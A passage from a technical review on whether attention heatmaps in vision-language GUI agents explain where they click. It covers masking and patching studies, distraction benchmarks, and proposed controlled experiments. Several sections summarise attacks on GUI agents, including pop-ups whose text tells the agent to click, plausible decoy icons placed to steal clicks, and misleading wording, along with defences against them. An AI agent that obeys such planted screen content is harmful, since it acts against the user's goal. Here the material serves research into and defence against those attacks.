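|---|---|---|
| None | 72.64% | 35.34% |
| The object without its outermost tokens | 72.35% | 31.73% |
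| The whole object | 11.27% | 5.92% |
| The object and one ring of tokens around it | 3.77% | 0.73% |
| Random tokens, 8% of the image | 71.71% | 35.09% |
| Random tokens, 16% of the image | 70.46% | 33.71% |

An object covered about 8% of the tokens in LLaVA and 10% to 13% in InternVL, so the random controls are similar in size. The difference between 11% and 71% is strong evidence that InternVL needs the object's own tokens to write the object's position.

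In the second row, InternVL produced nearly as many correct boxes from the object's outermost tokens alone. If the same holds for interfaces, masking one high-attention patch in the middle of a large button could leave the click unchanged even though the model depends on the button.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues next left the tokens in place and blocked later tokens from attending to the object, four layers at a time. In LLaVA, blocking attention in the early to middle layers reduced accuracy considerably, while blocking it in the later layers hardly reduced it at all. In InternVL, the middle to later layers mattered most. So a heatmap from a late layer of LLaVA can show attention that the model no longer needs for writing the object's position.

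To find individual heads, they used activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on the edited photograph, without the object, and replaced the output of one head with its output from the original photograph. For each run they computed the perplexity *P* of the correct answer, which is lower the more probable the model finds that answer. The mediation fraction measures how much of the difference between the two photographs a single head restores:

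$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

If the perplexity is 10 without the object, 2 with it, and 6 after patching one head, that head restores (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or half the difference. On 50 images, nearly all heads restored almost none of the difference. The few important heads were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL.

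A head that can restore an answer may not be necessary for producing it, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues switched off more and more heads by setting their outputs to zero, starting with those that had the highest fractions. Localization worsened much faster than when they switched off the same number of heads with fractions near zero. It also worsened sharply when they switched off the heads most important for naming objects, although few of these were among the most important for localization. They infer that the model first identifies an object and then works out where it is.

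In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same tools to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models GUI-Actor builds on. The model was given photographs of two objects next to each other and had to write a bounding box for each object and describe how they were arranged.

Replacing the tokens of the first object reduced its localization score from 84.53% to 19.60%, while replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 84.35%. The score for the second object barely changed. The model's accuracy on the objects' relative position, such as whether the first was to the left of the second, fell only from 96.11% to 94.79%.

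The same region can therefore be necessary for one output and barely needed for another, so a test based on questions about a screenshot wouldn't show what determines a click. Tokens outside an object also seem to hold coarse information about its position. When Liu and colleagues replaced an extra ring of tokens, accuracy on the arrangement question fell to 89.74%, compared with 94.51% for the random control.

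Switching off heads again did more damage when Liu and colleagues chose the ones with high mediation fractions. Some heads had negative fractions, meaning that patching them made the correct answer less probable. Removing those heads still gradually reduced the model's performance. An activation that does harm when copied into another run may be harmless or even useful in its original run.

These experiments show that models need the object's tokens and a small number of heads to write a position, but not that a heatmap would identify either. The researchers used annotations to locate the object and ranked the heads by their effect, not by where they attended. *Gaze Heads* (2026) comes closer to testing this by selecting heads whose attention moves to a different region when the query changes, and intervening on them. It applies the same intervention to the localization heads that Kang and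 colleagues identified by their compact attention.

Zhou and colleagues removed attention heads from GUI-AIMA, which clicks where these heads attend. Their result therefore shows which heads give useful maps, but again doesn't settle whether attention determines a click that a model writes as text.

### Replacing activations in a model that clicks too low

In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025), Neo, Zheng and colleagues studied UI-TARS 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs its clicks as text. Each image was a grey square of 476 by 476 pixels containing one coloured square, which the model was instructed to click. The image formed a grid of 17 by 17 patches, and the coloured square filled exactly one of them. With five colours and 289 positions, there were 1,445 images.

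The model clicked on the right patch in 413 images (28.6%). In 837 (57.9%), it clicked one patch too low, and in another 76 it clicked two patches too low. The paper's abstract gives an error rate of about 50%, but the error rate from these counts is 71.4%.

The model's earlier layers encoded the right position. Neo and colleagues trained probes, simple models that extract a piece of information from another model's internal vectors, and applied them at the marker that opens the coordinates in the model's answer. Around layer 14, the probes recovered the true position of the square with an average error below 10 pixels, less than half the width of a patch. In late layers, a probe predicted whether the model was about to click one patch too low with 80% accuracy, weighting the two outcomes equally.

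A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To find out which vectors affect the answer, the researchers patched activations between two images, one with a blue square at (154, 154) and one with it at (238, 238). They ran the model on the first image, replaced one token's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from the second image, and measured how far the answer's first digit shifted from 1 towards 2. They repeated this for every layer and token position. The effect was strong at the opening marker in layers 21 to 25 and at the bracket just before the first digit in the last two layers.

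Neo and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent the position accurately and that later layers distort it. The patching only partly supports this, because it used a single pair of images and measured the first digit of the horizontal coordinate, whereas the model's typical error is vertical. It shows where the model handles coordinates, but not where the downward shift begins.

The study examined activations rather than attention weights, so we don't know where attention peaked in the failed cases. If it peaked on the coloured square, the heatmap would have wrongly suggested an accurate click in most of the images. On a real toolbar or menu, a click one patch too low can trigger a different command. The model also assigned high probabilities to wrong digits, so a confidence check would probably have missed many of these errors.

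One possible explanation is that UI-TARS learned from real interfaces that the element to click is often below whatever stands out. If so, the error might be smaller on ordinary screens. Neo and colleagues call for tests on realistic interfaces.

### Feeding the attended patches back

If attention marks the candidates for a click, drawing the model's attention to those patches again should help it choose. Lin and colleagues built Re-Prefill on this idea, after observing that attention narrows to one region when the model starts to answer. The method needs no training. It adds another prefill, the pass in which the model processes the screenshot and the instruction before it writes anything.

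The model first processes the input as usual. In every layer, the method reads the attention from the last token of the prompt to each patch, averaged over the heads. It then sets a threshold τ at the 80th percentile of all these values and computes the share of the *L* layers in which patch *i* exceeds it:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\big[a_i^{(l)} > \tau\big]$$

It keeps every patch with *r*ᵢ of at least 0.1. In a model with 36 layers, a patch must therefore exceed the threshold in at least four layers.

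Next, the model processes a fresh copy of the whole input. In the first three layers, this copy can draw on everything from the first pass. From the fourth layer on, it can draw only on the instruction and the patches that the method kept. The model then writes the coordinates using the results of the first pass and the updated patches from the second.

The method selects patches much less strictly than the word "peak" suggests. By definition, the average patch exceeds τ in 20% of the layers. For that average to hold, the method would have to keep about 13% of the patches, even if those patches exceeded τ in all 36 layers and the rest exceeded it in three. On a screenshot with 4,000 patches, that is at least 500, which would normally cover many elements. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose permissive settings so that the right element would be included even when attention was strongest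 elsewhere.

Re-Prefill raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro from 65.8% to 70.1%. Both figures include a second look at an enlarged crop around the first prediction. Three other models gained 2.1 to 2.5 points. To find out where the improvement came from, Lin and colleagues changed parts of the method:

| Version, with Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No second pass | 65.8% | – |
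| Patches from the first pass repeated, no second pass | 66.0% | 0.2 |
| Second pass with random patches | 69.1% | 3.3 |
| Second pass with all patches | 69.4% | 3.6 |
| Second pass with attended patches | 70.1% | 4.3 |

Random patches give about three quarters of the gain from patches chosen by attention, and using all patches gives slightly more than random ones. Choosing by attention adds 1.0 point over random patches, or about 16 more correct clicks out of 1,581, and 0.7 points over all patches. Lin and colleagues say that the second pass is the main source of the improvement and that selecting patches adds to it.

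Even the small advantage of attention is uncertain. The researchers tried 20 combinations of the two thresholds on the same benchmark and adopted the best one. Scores ranged from 69.2% to 70.1%, and the lowest equals the score for random patches and is slightly below the score for using all patches. A fairer comparison would choose the thresholds on one set of screenshots and test them on another.

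The second pass probably helps so much because of the input order. The screenshot comes before the instruction, so in the first pass the model processes the patches without access to the instruction. In the second pass, the instruction comes before the new copy of the screenshot, so the model can use it when processing those patches. Feeding back only the instruction, without any patches, would test this explanation.

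Re-Prefill therefore provides little evidence that the attended region determines the click. A more direct test would feed back the patches of one wrong element. If the clicks moved to that element more often than to others of the same size, this would show that the choice of patches affects the click.

### Cropping to where attention points

*MVP* (multiple view prediction) takes the 100 patches with the highest attention, crops the parts of the screenshot where they are most concentrated, and has the model predict a click in each crop. It then groups the predicted points and clicks the centre of the largest group. With four crops, this raised the ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy of GTA1-7B, a model trained for GUI grounding, from 49.8% to 61.7%.

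The result depended heavily on which token supplied the attention. All four versions below read it from the 20th layer:

| Token that supplies the attention | Target inside one of the crops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comma between the two coordinates | 83.4% | 61.7% |
| All words of the instruction, averaged | 79.5% | 60.5% |
| First token of the answer | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| Last token of the answer | 50.9% | 33.3% |

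The model performs much worse with crops chosen from the last token's attention than with no crops. Unlike in Re-Prefill, the choice of region clearly matters here, but cropping is a much harsher intervention. If the target lies outside every crop, the model can't click it, regardless of what role attention played in the original run. The table therefore shows how well each map locates the target, but gives little evidence of whether the model used that map to choose its first click.

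The comma also comes after the model has written the horizontal coordinate. As in Chauhan and Ilyasov's phone model, that coordinate may steer the attention read at the comma. That doesn't matter for choosing good crops, but it would matter to a developer looking for the cause of a click.

*MVP* includes two controls for the extra computation. Sampling five answers from GTA1-7B on the full screenshot left accuracy at 49.8%, and at least one of the five was right on 52.4% of the items. With the full screenshot and four crops, at least one answer was right on 70.2%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the screenshot by padding its borders raised accuracy from 55.0% to 60.2%, while crops chosen by attention raised it to 65.3%. So about half of the gain is possible without using attention to choose crops. Random crops of the same size would be a better control, because padding doesn't enlarge anything.

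The attention peak alone was a poor guide to the target. Clicking the centre of the patch with the highest attention was accurate 15.1% of the time for GTA1-7B and 14.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Both models did far better by writing coordinates. This gap is partly because a patch is coarse compared with a small icon, but it also means that for many correct clicks, the attention map *MVP* used did not peak on the target.

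With Qwen3-VL-8B, the method corrected 209 wrong clicks and spoiled 46 correct ones. In 16 of those 46, none of the crops contained the target, typically because the instruction was as vague as "forward" or "zoom in" and attention spread over unrelated regions. The model had found these targets on the full screenshot, so at least in these cases it must have used more than the most attended regions.

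### A masking test for clicks

None of these experiments hides the region where attention peaks on a screenshot and compares the effect with hiding a different region. Researchers can combine the existing methods to run this test on any open model that writes coordinates.

1. **Fix the map in advance.** Choose the token, layers and heads before looking at any results. With over a thousand maps per token, a search would almost certainly turn up one whose peak seems to matter.
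2. **Record the original run.** For each screenshot, note the attention peak, the click, and the elements on which they fall.
3. **Hide the attended region.** Replace all patches of the element under the peak with an average patch vector, and repeat the test with one extra ring of patches. The photographs suggest that hiding only the brightest patch would often be too little.
4. **Hide a control region.** Do the same to a region of equal size that contains neither the peak, the click nor the target. Another button or icon is a better control than empty background. Several controls per screenshot are better than one.
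5. **Compare the clicks.** Count how often the click moves to a different element under each mask.

The control is essential because harmless changes can also move clicks. *MVP* reports that changes such as visual noise, a 28-pixel shift or an added triangle turned correct clicks into wrong ones at rates of 3.5% to 5.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.6% to 9.8% for GTA1-7B. The changes also made some wrong clicks correct.

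Suppose the test covers 200 screenshots and gives these results:

| | Control hidden: click moves | Control hidden: click stays |
|---|---|---|
| Attended region hidden: click moves | 8 | 82 |
| Attended region hidden: click stays | 6 | 104 |

Hiding the attended region moves 90 clicks (45%), and hiding the control moves 14 (7%). The clicks that distinguish the two regions are the 82 that move only when the attended region is hidden and the 6 that move only when the control is hidden. If these numbers were 12 and 9, the attended region would have no clear advantage over any other part of the screen. The 104 clicks that move in neither case would also need an explanation.

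The model may remember where a button usually is. *Agent-ScanKit* (2025) tests this by blacking out the target or by editing it out and filling the gap from the surrounding pixels. It takes unchanged performance as a sign that the agent relies on memorised positions. If the masking test is done on pixels instead of patch vectors, editing the target out is better than blacking it out, because a black rectangle is conspicuous and may attract a click.

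When the attention peak lies on the clicked element, hiding that element also removes the click's target. The click would then probably move even if the model had located the element through heads that are not in the heatmap. Screenshots where the peak and the click fall on different elements are more informative because one can hide each element separately. If the click moves when the clicked element is hidden but not when the element at the peak is hidden, the peak had little influence on the choice.

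One can test the attention itself by leaving the screenshot intact and blocking the text tokens from attending to the region, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues did with photographs. Blocking only the heads and layers that produced the heatmap, and then doing the same for the control region, shows whether the click depends on the weights the heatmap displays. If the click moves only when all heads are blocked, the model uses the region, but the published heatmap doesn't show how.

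## Testing whether distractors draw attention away

Masking removes a region from the screenshot. To test whether a distractor draws attention away from the target, researchers instead add an element and look at what changes. The new element could become bright for at least three reasons that look the same on a heatmap, and the interpretation depends on which one applies.

### Three causes that look alike

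Suppose the instruction is "save the file" and attention peaks somewhere other than the Save button. If the peak is on a large red upgrade banner, the likely cause is salience. If it is on a button labelled "Save as template", the likely cause is similarity, because the element resembles the target in look or meaning. If it is on an empty stretch of toolbar, it may be an attention sink, which Kang and colleagues recognise by extreme values in a token's hidden state. Chen and colleagues group such cases together as "background distractions", but each reacts differently to a change:

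| Cause | Another instruction | Element made small and grey | Attention to it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Stays bright | Fades | Click may change |
| Similarity | Usually fades | Mostly stays bright | Click may change |
| Attention sink | Stays bright | No predictable effect | Click rarely changes |

An element can also combine causes, like a bright red button labelled "Save as template".

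In many published failures, the model clicked something similar to the target. In *WinDeskGround* (2026), a benchmark of desktops with several open windows, the model UGround was asked to click the "Like" button in a video player but clicked an identical thumbs-up icon in the background. In *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model asked for the "First Name" textbox clicked the words "First Name" above it. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) describes a related error in four of its eight case studies, where the instruction locates the target relative to a landmark and clicks cluster on the landmark. Strong models found those eight cases especially hard, so they don't show how common the error is.

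Different models also often click the same wrong element. In *ConClick*, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models. Of the items that at least two models got wrong, 55% to 79%, depending on the dataset, had a distractor that more than one model clicked. This suggests that the shared errors come from something about the screen rather than a quirk of one model, but either salience or similarity would produce them.

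Models may not notice the things that stand out to people. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) tested models on images with one odd item, such as a grid of 49 shapes in which one differs in colour, size or orientation. The models often failed to report the item, which most people notice at once. Researchers therefore can't assume that a red banner will distract a model without measuring the model's response to it.

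### How much attention a new element takes by itself

Any new element takes some attention from the rest of the screen, because softmax weights have to add up to one. Let *Z* be the sum of the exponentials before the element is there, and *E* the amount that its patches add. If no other score changes, every old weight shrinks by the same factor:

$$a_i' = \frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{Z+E} = a_i\,(1-m), \qquad m = \frac{E}{Z+E}$$

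Here *m* is the new element's share of attention. If *m* is 10%, a target that had 30% drops to 27% and a button that had 5% drops to 4.5%, so the target still gets six times as much attention as the button. The peak moves only if one patch of the new element gets more attention than every patch of the target.

In a real model, adding an element can also change the other elements' scores, because patches exchange information before the text tokens attend to them. If the target loses more attention than the formula predicts, the new element's effect goes beyond taking its own share.

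Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, measured this competition between whole images. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about one image, with up to five irrelevant images also in the input. About 10% to 15% of the attention from the question's tokens went to images, and this changed little with the number of distractors. The relevant image's share of that attention fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five.

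A large drop is expected, because an equal division would have given the relevant image 50% of the attention with one distractor and 17% with five. The relevant image received 1.3 to 1.9 times as much attention as the average distractor when there was one distractor, and 1.5 to 3.2 times as much when there were five. The model's preference for the relevant image did not weaken, even though the five distractors together had most of the attention.

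The size of the added region matters for the same reason. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that attention to the image roughly doubled, from 0.96% to 2.04%, when a first visual distractor appeared, and attributes this largely to the bigger canvas. The image's share of all tokens grew by only about half, from 8.8% to 13.3%, so size explains part of the rise but apparently not all of it. Adding three more distractors without enlarging the canvas did not raise attention further.

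### Unrelated content on ordinary screens

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unrelated content on the screen distracts agents when nobody is trying to mislead them. The user has a legitimate goal, and the agent is working normally. The researchers built 1,198 screenshots from realistic page templates and used GPT-4 to write the distractions.

| Scenario | Screenshots | Distraction | Right action | Distracting share of the available actions |
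|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up box | 662 | Box that suggests another task | Decline or close it | 57% |
| Search | 250 | Invented result among real ones | Open a real result | 18% |
| Recommendation | 176 | Invented product among real ones | Choose a real product | 25% |
| Chat | 110 | Messages that suggest another action | Use the right control | 4% |

The last column is roughly how often an agent would follow the distraction if it picked an available action at random.

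Ma and colleagues prompted the models in three ways. The direct prompt gave the model only the goal and the screenshot. The chain-of-thought prompt had it list the elements it could click before choosing an action. The third prompt included a correct list of the available actions, which removed most of the difficulty of reading the screen. Ma and colleagues classed each action as right, distracted or invalid. Most models named an element in words, while CogAgent and SeeClick, two models specialised in interfaces, gave coordinates.

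| Model | Right action, all scenarios | Distracted, all scenarios | Pop-ups: direct | Pop-ups: chain of thought | Pop-ups: actions listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 17.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4V | 67.8% | 14.0% | 6.6% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| CogAgent | 53.3% | 16.8% | 30.6% | – | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.1% | 16.3% | 22.4% | 54.9% | 72.4% |
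| MiniCPM | 37.2% | 24.4% | 27.9% | 48.6% | 47.7% |
| GLM-4V | 36.7% | 28.4% | 59.1% | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| SeeClick | 31.8% | 6.8% | 2.2% | – | 12.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 30.8% | 21.2% | 15.9% | 30.4% | 75.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 30.7% | 14.8% | 27.1% | 76.9% | 77.5% |

The first two columns of numbers show results for the direct prompt, averaged over the four scenarios. These averages hide large differences. GPT-4V followed the distraction in 4.8% of the search screens but in 34.6% of the chats, where a random choice would do so about 4% of the time. GLM-4V's higher rate of 59.1% on pop-ups is close to the 57% expected from a random choice.

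A low rate of following pop-ups isn't always a good sign either. SeeClick followed few pop-ups because 91% of its actions on those screens were invalid. It often clicked the top right corner of the screen, apparently because close buttons are usually there.

Ma and colleagues conclude that better perception doesn't prevent distraction and sometimes makes it worse. This seems right for GPT-4o. On pop-up screens, the distracted share of its valid actions rose from 7% with the direct prompt to 26% when the prompt listed the actions. MiniCPM's distracted share of all actions also rose, from 27.9% to 47.7%, but almost all of its actions became valid with the list, and the distracted share of its valid actions fell from 66% to 48%.

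The study measured the models' behaviour but not their attention. It also can't separate the effect of salience from that of meaning, because GPT-4 was told to produce distractions that were tempting and closely related to the user's goal. In an additional test on only eight goals, deliberately misleading wording raised GPT-4o's distracted rate from 5% to between 33% and 40%, so wording alone can have a large effect. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

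### Size, colour and position

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and altered the styling and placement of the first item on each, without changing its content. The 48 variants covered background colour, text colour, font, font size, position, card size, sharpness and order in the list. Four agents scrolled through each page and chose an item, 50 times per variant.

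A coloured background raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average, and enlarging the item's card also raised it. Moving the item down the page or into a sidebar usually reduced clicks. For each agent, the table compares the unchanged item with the variants that had the most and the fewest clicks, averaged over the websites.

| Agent | Unchanged | Most clicks | Fewest clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
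| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | Larger text: 40.9% | Sidebar: 6.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 36.4% | Orange background: 49.6% | Sidebar: 5.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | Card enlarged by half: 68.0% | Slightly blurred picture: 6.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0% | Green background: 77.0% | Last in the list: 3.0% |

The average effect of colour obscures differences between colours. GLM-4.1V clicked the item 77% of the time when its background was green and 6% when it was purple. Both backgrounds are vivid, so contrast alone can't explain the difference.

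Yu and colleagues counted how often the agent mentioned the item in its written reasoning instead of recording its attention. They report that mentions and clicks generally rise together. But the green background almost tripled GLM-4.1V's clicks, while mentions fell slightly, from 41.4% to 39.8%. The agent must often have clicked the item without mentioning it, so mentions are a poor substitute for an attention map.

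The task also differs from GUI grounding, because several hotels or laptops could satisfy the request. The results show that appearance can influence the choice between acceptable items, but not that a bright banner would draw a click away from the one button the user asked for. Position effects are also ambiguous, since an agent may reasonably treat the first result as the most relevant.

### Plausible but wrong elements

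Visible clutter seems to attract few clicks when it is unrelated to the instruction. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added harmless icons to 885 screenshots without covering the target. Some icons were plausible answers to the instruction, though not near-copies of the target, and others were random. Because the study tested deliberate attacks, its figures show what an adversary can achieve after repeated attempts, not how often distractors cause errors on normal screens.

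With plausible icons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the target at least once on 22.2% of the screenshots it had originally got right, compared with about 3.2% with random icons. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 31.7% and about 8.4%.

Where the misses landed is more informative. Once a model had missed the target on a screenshot, Yang and colleagues continued with further attempts and recorded the clicks:

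| Later attempts | Missed the target | Clicked an added icon |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, random icons | 57.9% | 0.75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, plausible icons | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, random icons | 35.4% | 0.45% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, plausible icons | 52.1% | 16.0% |

Plausible and random icons caused UI-TARS to miss equally often, but only the plausible ones attracted its clicks. Random icons can evidently cause a miss without attracting the click, so an added element could change the outcome without becoming the peak of a heatmap.

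The plausible icons also had deliberately chosen positions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate meaning. When Yang and colleagues put plausible icons in random places, UI-TARS still clicked one on 16.3% of the screenshots, compared with 23.7% for the full method. Meaning therefore seems to account for most of the effect, and position for some of it.

Nobody measured attention in these runs. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another study of attacks, includes a pair of heatmaps in which attention concentrated on a planted image when the attack worked and spread over the page when it failed. Two examples can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that attention and clicks sometimes land on the same element.

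### Attention on a pop-up's two buttons

In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) recorded both attention and choices. They studied pop-ups with two buttons, a cross that closes the box and one that confirms an unwanted action. For each of the 28 layers in their main model, Qwen2-VL-7B, they computed relative attention from the last token, as in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, and took the nine values in the three-by-three square of patches around each button.

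They then compared these sets of nine values between screenshots using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The model answered correctly on both screenshots in some pairs and on only one in others. Up to about layer 21, the similarity was close to 1 for both kinds of pair. It differed most between the two kinds in layers 21 to 26, especially around the cross.

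This measure compares the pattern of attention around a button and ignores the amount. The values (1, 2, 1) and (10, 20, 10) have a similarity of 1, although the second button gets ten times as much attention. So the amount of attention each button receives in the early layers could differ greatly without the measure showing it.

When Yan and colleagues multiplied the weights of both the attention blocks and the MLP blocks (the small networks that process each token after attention) by 1.1 in layers 21 to 26, the model closed fewer pop-ups. Amplifying these late layers might have been expected to help the model choose correctly if they decide between the two buttons. Yan and colleagues then searched for a better range and found that amplifying layers 7 to 18 raised the share of pop-ups the model closed from 8.05% to 84.80% on the pop-up screenshots by Ma and colleagues.

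A second set of tests used 200 screenshots with 12 pop-ups each. Each pop-up's text was either related or unrelated to the instruction. Yan and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned the model about pop-ups and asked it to reason first.

| Model and pop-up text | No defence | Amplified layers | Warning prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, unrelated | 18.9% | 66.4% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
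| Qwen2-VL-7B, related | 14.8% | 68.3% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B, unrelated | 68.6% | 81.2% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B, related | 60.8% | 78.0% | 75.2% | 90.3% |

Only closing the pop-up counts as success here, so a model fails if it confirms the pop-up or ignores it and clicks the page behind it. The test also asked the models for a button's name instead of coordinates, and the prompt listed the cross as its first example of an answer. A change that made a model more likely to copy the example would therefore have raised the score. Copying can't explain all of the improvement, because OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, which had to give coordinates, improved from 13.27% to 85.31% on the screenshots by Ma and colleagues.

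Amplification also raised attention to the cross when it worked and lowered it when it failed. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that misaligned attention is a core weakness of these agents. A further experiment of theirs makes that doubtful:

| Weights amplified in Qwen2-VL-7B | Pop-ups closed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.05% |
| Attention only | 0.95% |
| MLP only | 0.47% |
| Attention and MLP | 84.80% |

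Amplifying attention alone made the model close even fewer pop-ups than before. If too little attention to the cross were the main problem, this should have helped at least somewhat. The defence depends on changing two parts of each layer together, which alters every later computation. That change could increase both attention to the cross and clicks on it without one causing the other.

It is also unclear how far the method changes attention directly. The published formula multiplies only the output of each block, which leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged. But according to the description, the factor applies to every weight matrix, including those for queries and keys. If so, scaling both by 1.1 would raise the attention scores by about 21%, ignoring bias terms, and make the softmax sharper. For two patches with scores of 2 and 1, the ratio of their attention weights would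 rise from 2.7 to 3.4. Sharpening favours whichever patch already has the higher score, whether it shows the cross or the confirm button.

The late divergence may occur because the middle layers determine which button to choose and attention in layers 21 to 26 merely reflects that choice. Amplifying those later layers would then not correct the choice and could disrupt how the model writes its answer. The experiments don't test this explanation directly. If it is true, a heatmap from a late layer would still help predict the choice.

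In longer tasks, amplification improved pop-up closing more than task completion. Yan and colleagues took 224 phone tasks that OS-Atlas-Pro-7B normally completed without error and inserted one pop-up near the top of the screen in each. Amplification raised the share of pop-ups closed from 19.6% to 41.9%, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 18.8% to 30.4%. Amplification must therefore have caused errors at other steps.

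The 12 pop-ups come close to a test of salience because they vary in size, text colour and meaning. Without a defence, Qwen2-VL closed 22.9% of the small pop-ups with unrelated text and 13.6% of the large ones, while LLaVA closed 61.6% of the small ones and 73.2% of the large ones. Text colour made little difference, though on average the models closed pop-ups with red text slightly more often than those with black text. Both models closed fewer pop-ups when the text was related.

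But a larger pop-up also hides more of the screen, so its effect may come from what it covers. The unrelated text isn't neutral either, because it includes an instruction to click. Yan and colleagues also don't report attention separately for each of the 12 pop-ups, so we don't know whether the larger or redder ones drew more attention.

### Blocking attention to a distractor

Huynh and colleagues' experiments with whole images provide the best evidence that attention to a distractor can cause an error. They tested three open models on 9,052 multiple-choice questions and found that adding five irrelevant images reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average. Part of this loss might have come from the longer input, so they replaced the distractors with black images of the same size. Accuracy then fell by only 3.2 points, which suggests that the content of the distractors caused about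 three quarters of the original loss.

They then blocked text tokens in Qwen2.5-VL from attending to the distractors in layers 9 to 17. This corrected 47% of the errors that the distractors had caused and made only 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Blocking attention between images in the same layers corrected 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong. Unlike amplifying whole layers, this experiment cuts a specific connection and compares the result with cutting another one.

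A heatmap from the token that produces the answer would barely have shown the problem. That token put more than 90% of its attention on text, and adding five distractors raised its attention to images only from 3.6% to 5.1%. The distractors affected the answer largely through the question's tokens. If the same happens with interfaces, a heatmap taken just before the click could look almost normal while a distractor is changing the result.

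With five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL lost 13.1 points, and naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of them. Distractors can therefore lower performance even when the prompt identifies the right image. It is uncertain how far this applies to clicks, because a click mostly requires finding the right place, while answering a question about an image also requires reasoning about what is there.

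*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) separates the effect of a visual cue from that of similar content, again using images rather than interfaces. A model has to match a marked place in one image to one of several options in another. When the marker is moved to a place that matches a wrong option, attention shifts to the new place, and the model's answer can change to that option. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the option that now matches the marker directs 5.2 percentage points more of its attention to the marked place than the other options do. The previously correct option still favors its own, now unmarked, place by 0.9 points. The marker therefore affects attention much more than similarity does here, but similarity still has some effect.

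In the same work, multiplying the attention scores in the relevant heads by 1.5 or 2 didn't improve accuracy on either of the two non-synthetic test sets. As with the pop-ups, more attention of the right kind wasn't enough to produce more correct answers.

### A matched-screenshot test for salience

To isolate the effect of salience in interfaces, a researcher could start with screenshots on which the model clicks correctly and add one element to each, always in the same free space and without covering or moving anything else. The researcher would vary the element's size and contrast independently of its label's meaning, and use a plain grey panel without text as a neutral control. For every version, they would record the click and an attention map from tokens, layers and heads chosen in advance. Instruction tokens are worth including as well as answer tokens, because the answer token revealed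 so little in the experiments with whole images.

Suppose a screenshot has 2,500 patches and an added bright banner covers 50 of them, or 2% of the screen. The banner receives 10% of the attention to the image. This is five times its share of the area, but that ratio alone doesn't show that brightness is the cause. If a grey panel in the same place receives 3%, the banner's colour and label account for the other seven percentage points.

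Now suppose that before the change, the free space held 1.5% of the attention and the target held 30%, spread evenly over four patches. Everything outside the free space had 98.5% and now has 90%. If the banner only takes up room, the target's share should fall to

$$30\% \times \frac{90}{98.5} \approx 27.4\%$$

If the map shows 21% instead, the banner has also lowered the target's scores relative to the rest of the screen.

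Even so, the peak would probably stay where it was. If the target holds 27.4% of the attention, each of its patches holds about 6.9%, while the banner's patches average 0.2%. The peak would move to the banner only if most of the banner's 10% fell on a single patch. A study that records only the peak would therefore miss this drift in attention.

The next step is to vary appearance and meaning separately. The following results are invented:

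| Added element | Attention on it | Clicks on it |
|---|---|---|
| Grey panel without text | 3% | 0% |
| Dull, unrelated label | 4% | 1% |
| Bright, unrelated label | 10% | 2% |
| Dull, related label | 8% | 15% |
| Bright, related label | 14% | 16% |

Brightness raises attention by six points whether or not the label is related, but it raises clicks by only one point. A related label raises attention by four points and clicks by 14. In this example, brightness would be the main reason the heatmap changes, but clicks would change mainly because of the related label. A developer who reduced attention to bright elements would get cleaner heatmaps but almost as many wrong clicks.

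If a related label draws attention because of its meaning, it should draw less when the same screenshots are run with a different instruction. Checking the added element's patches for the extreme hidden values of an attention sink would show whether the added attention is related to the element's appearance. If the click moves to the added element, blocking the text tokens from attending to that element would show whether attention caused the move. Blocking attention to the grey panel in the same way would give a baseline for how often the intervention itself moves clicks.

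No published study appears to have run this test on interfaces. Yu and colleagues varied appearance while keeping meaning fixed, but recorded only clicks and mentions. Yan and colleagues measured attention, but their larger pop-ups also hid more of the screen. The experiments that combine controlled distractors, attention measurements and interventions all use questions about images.

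## Penalising attention on the wrong regions during training

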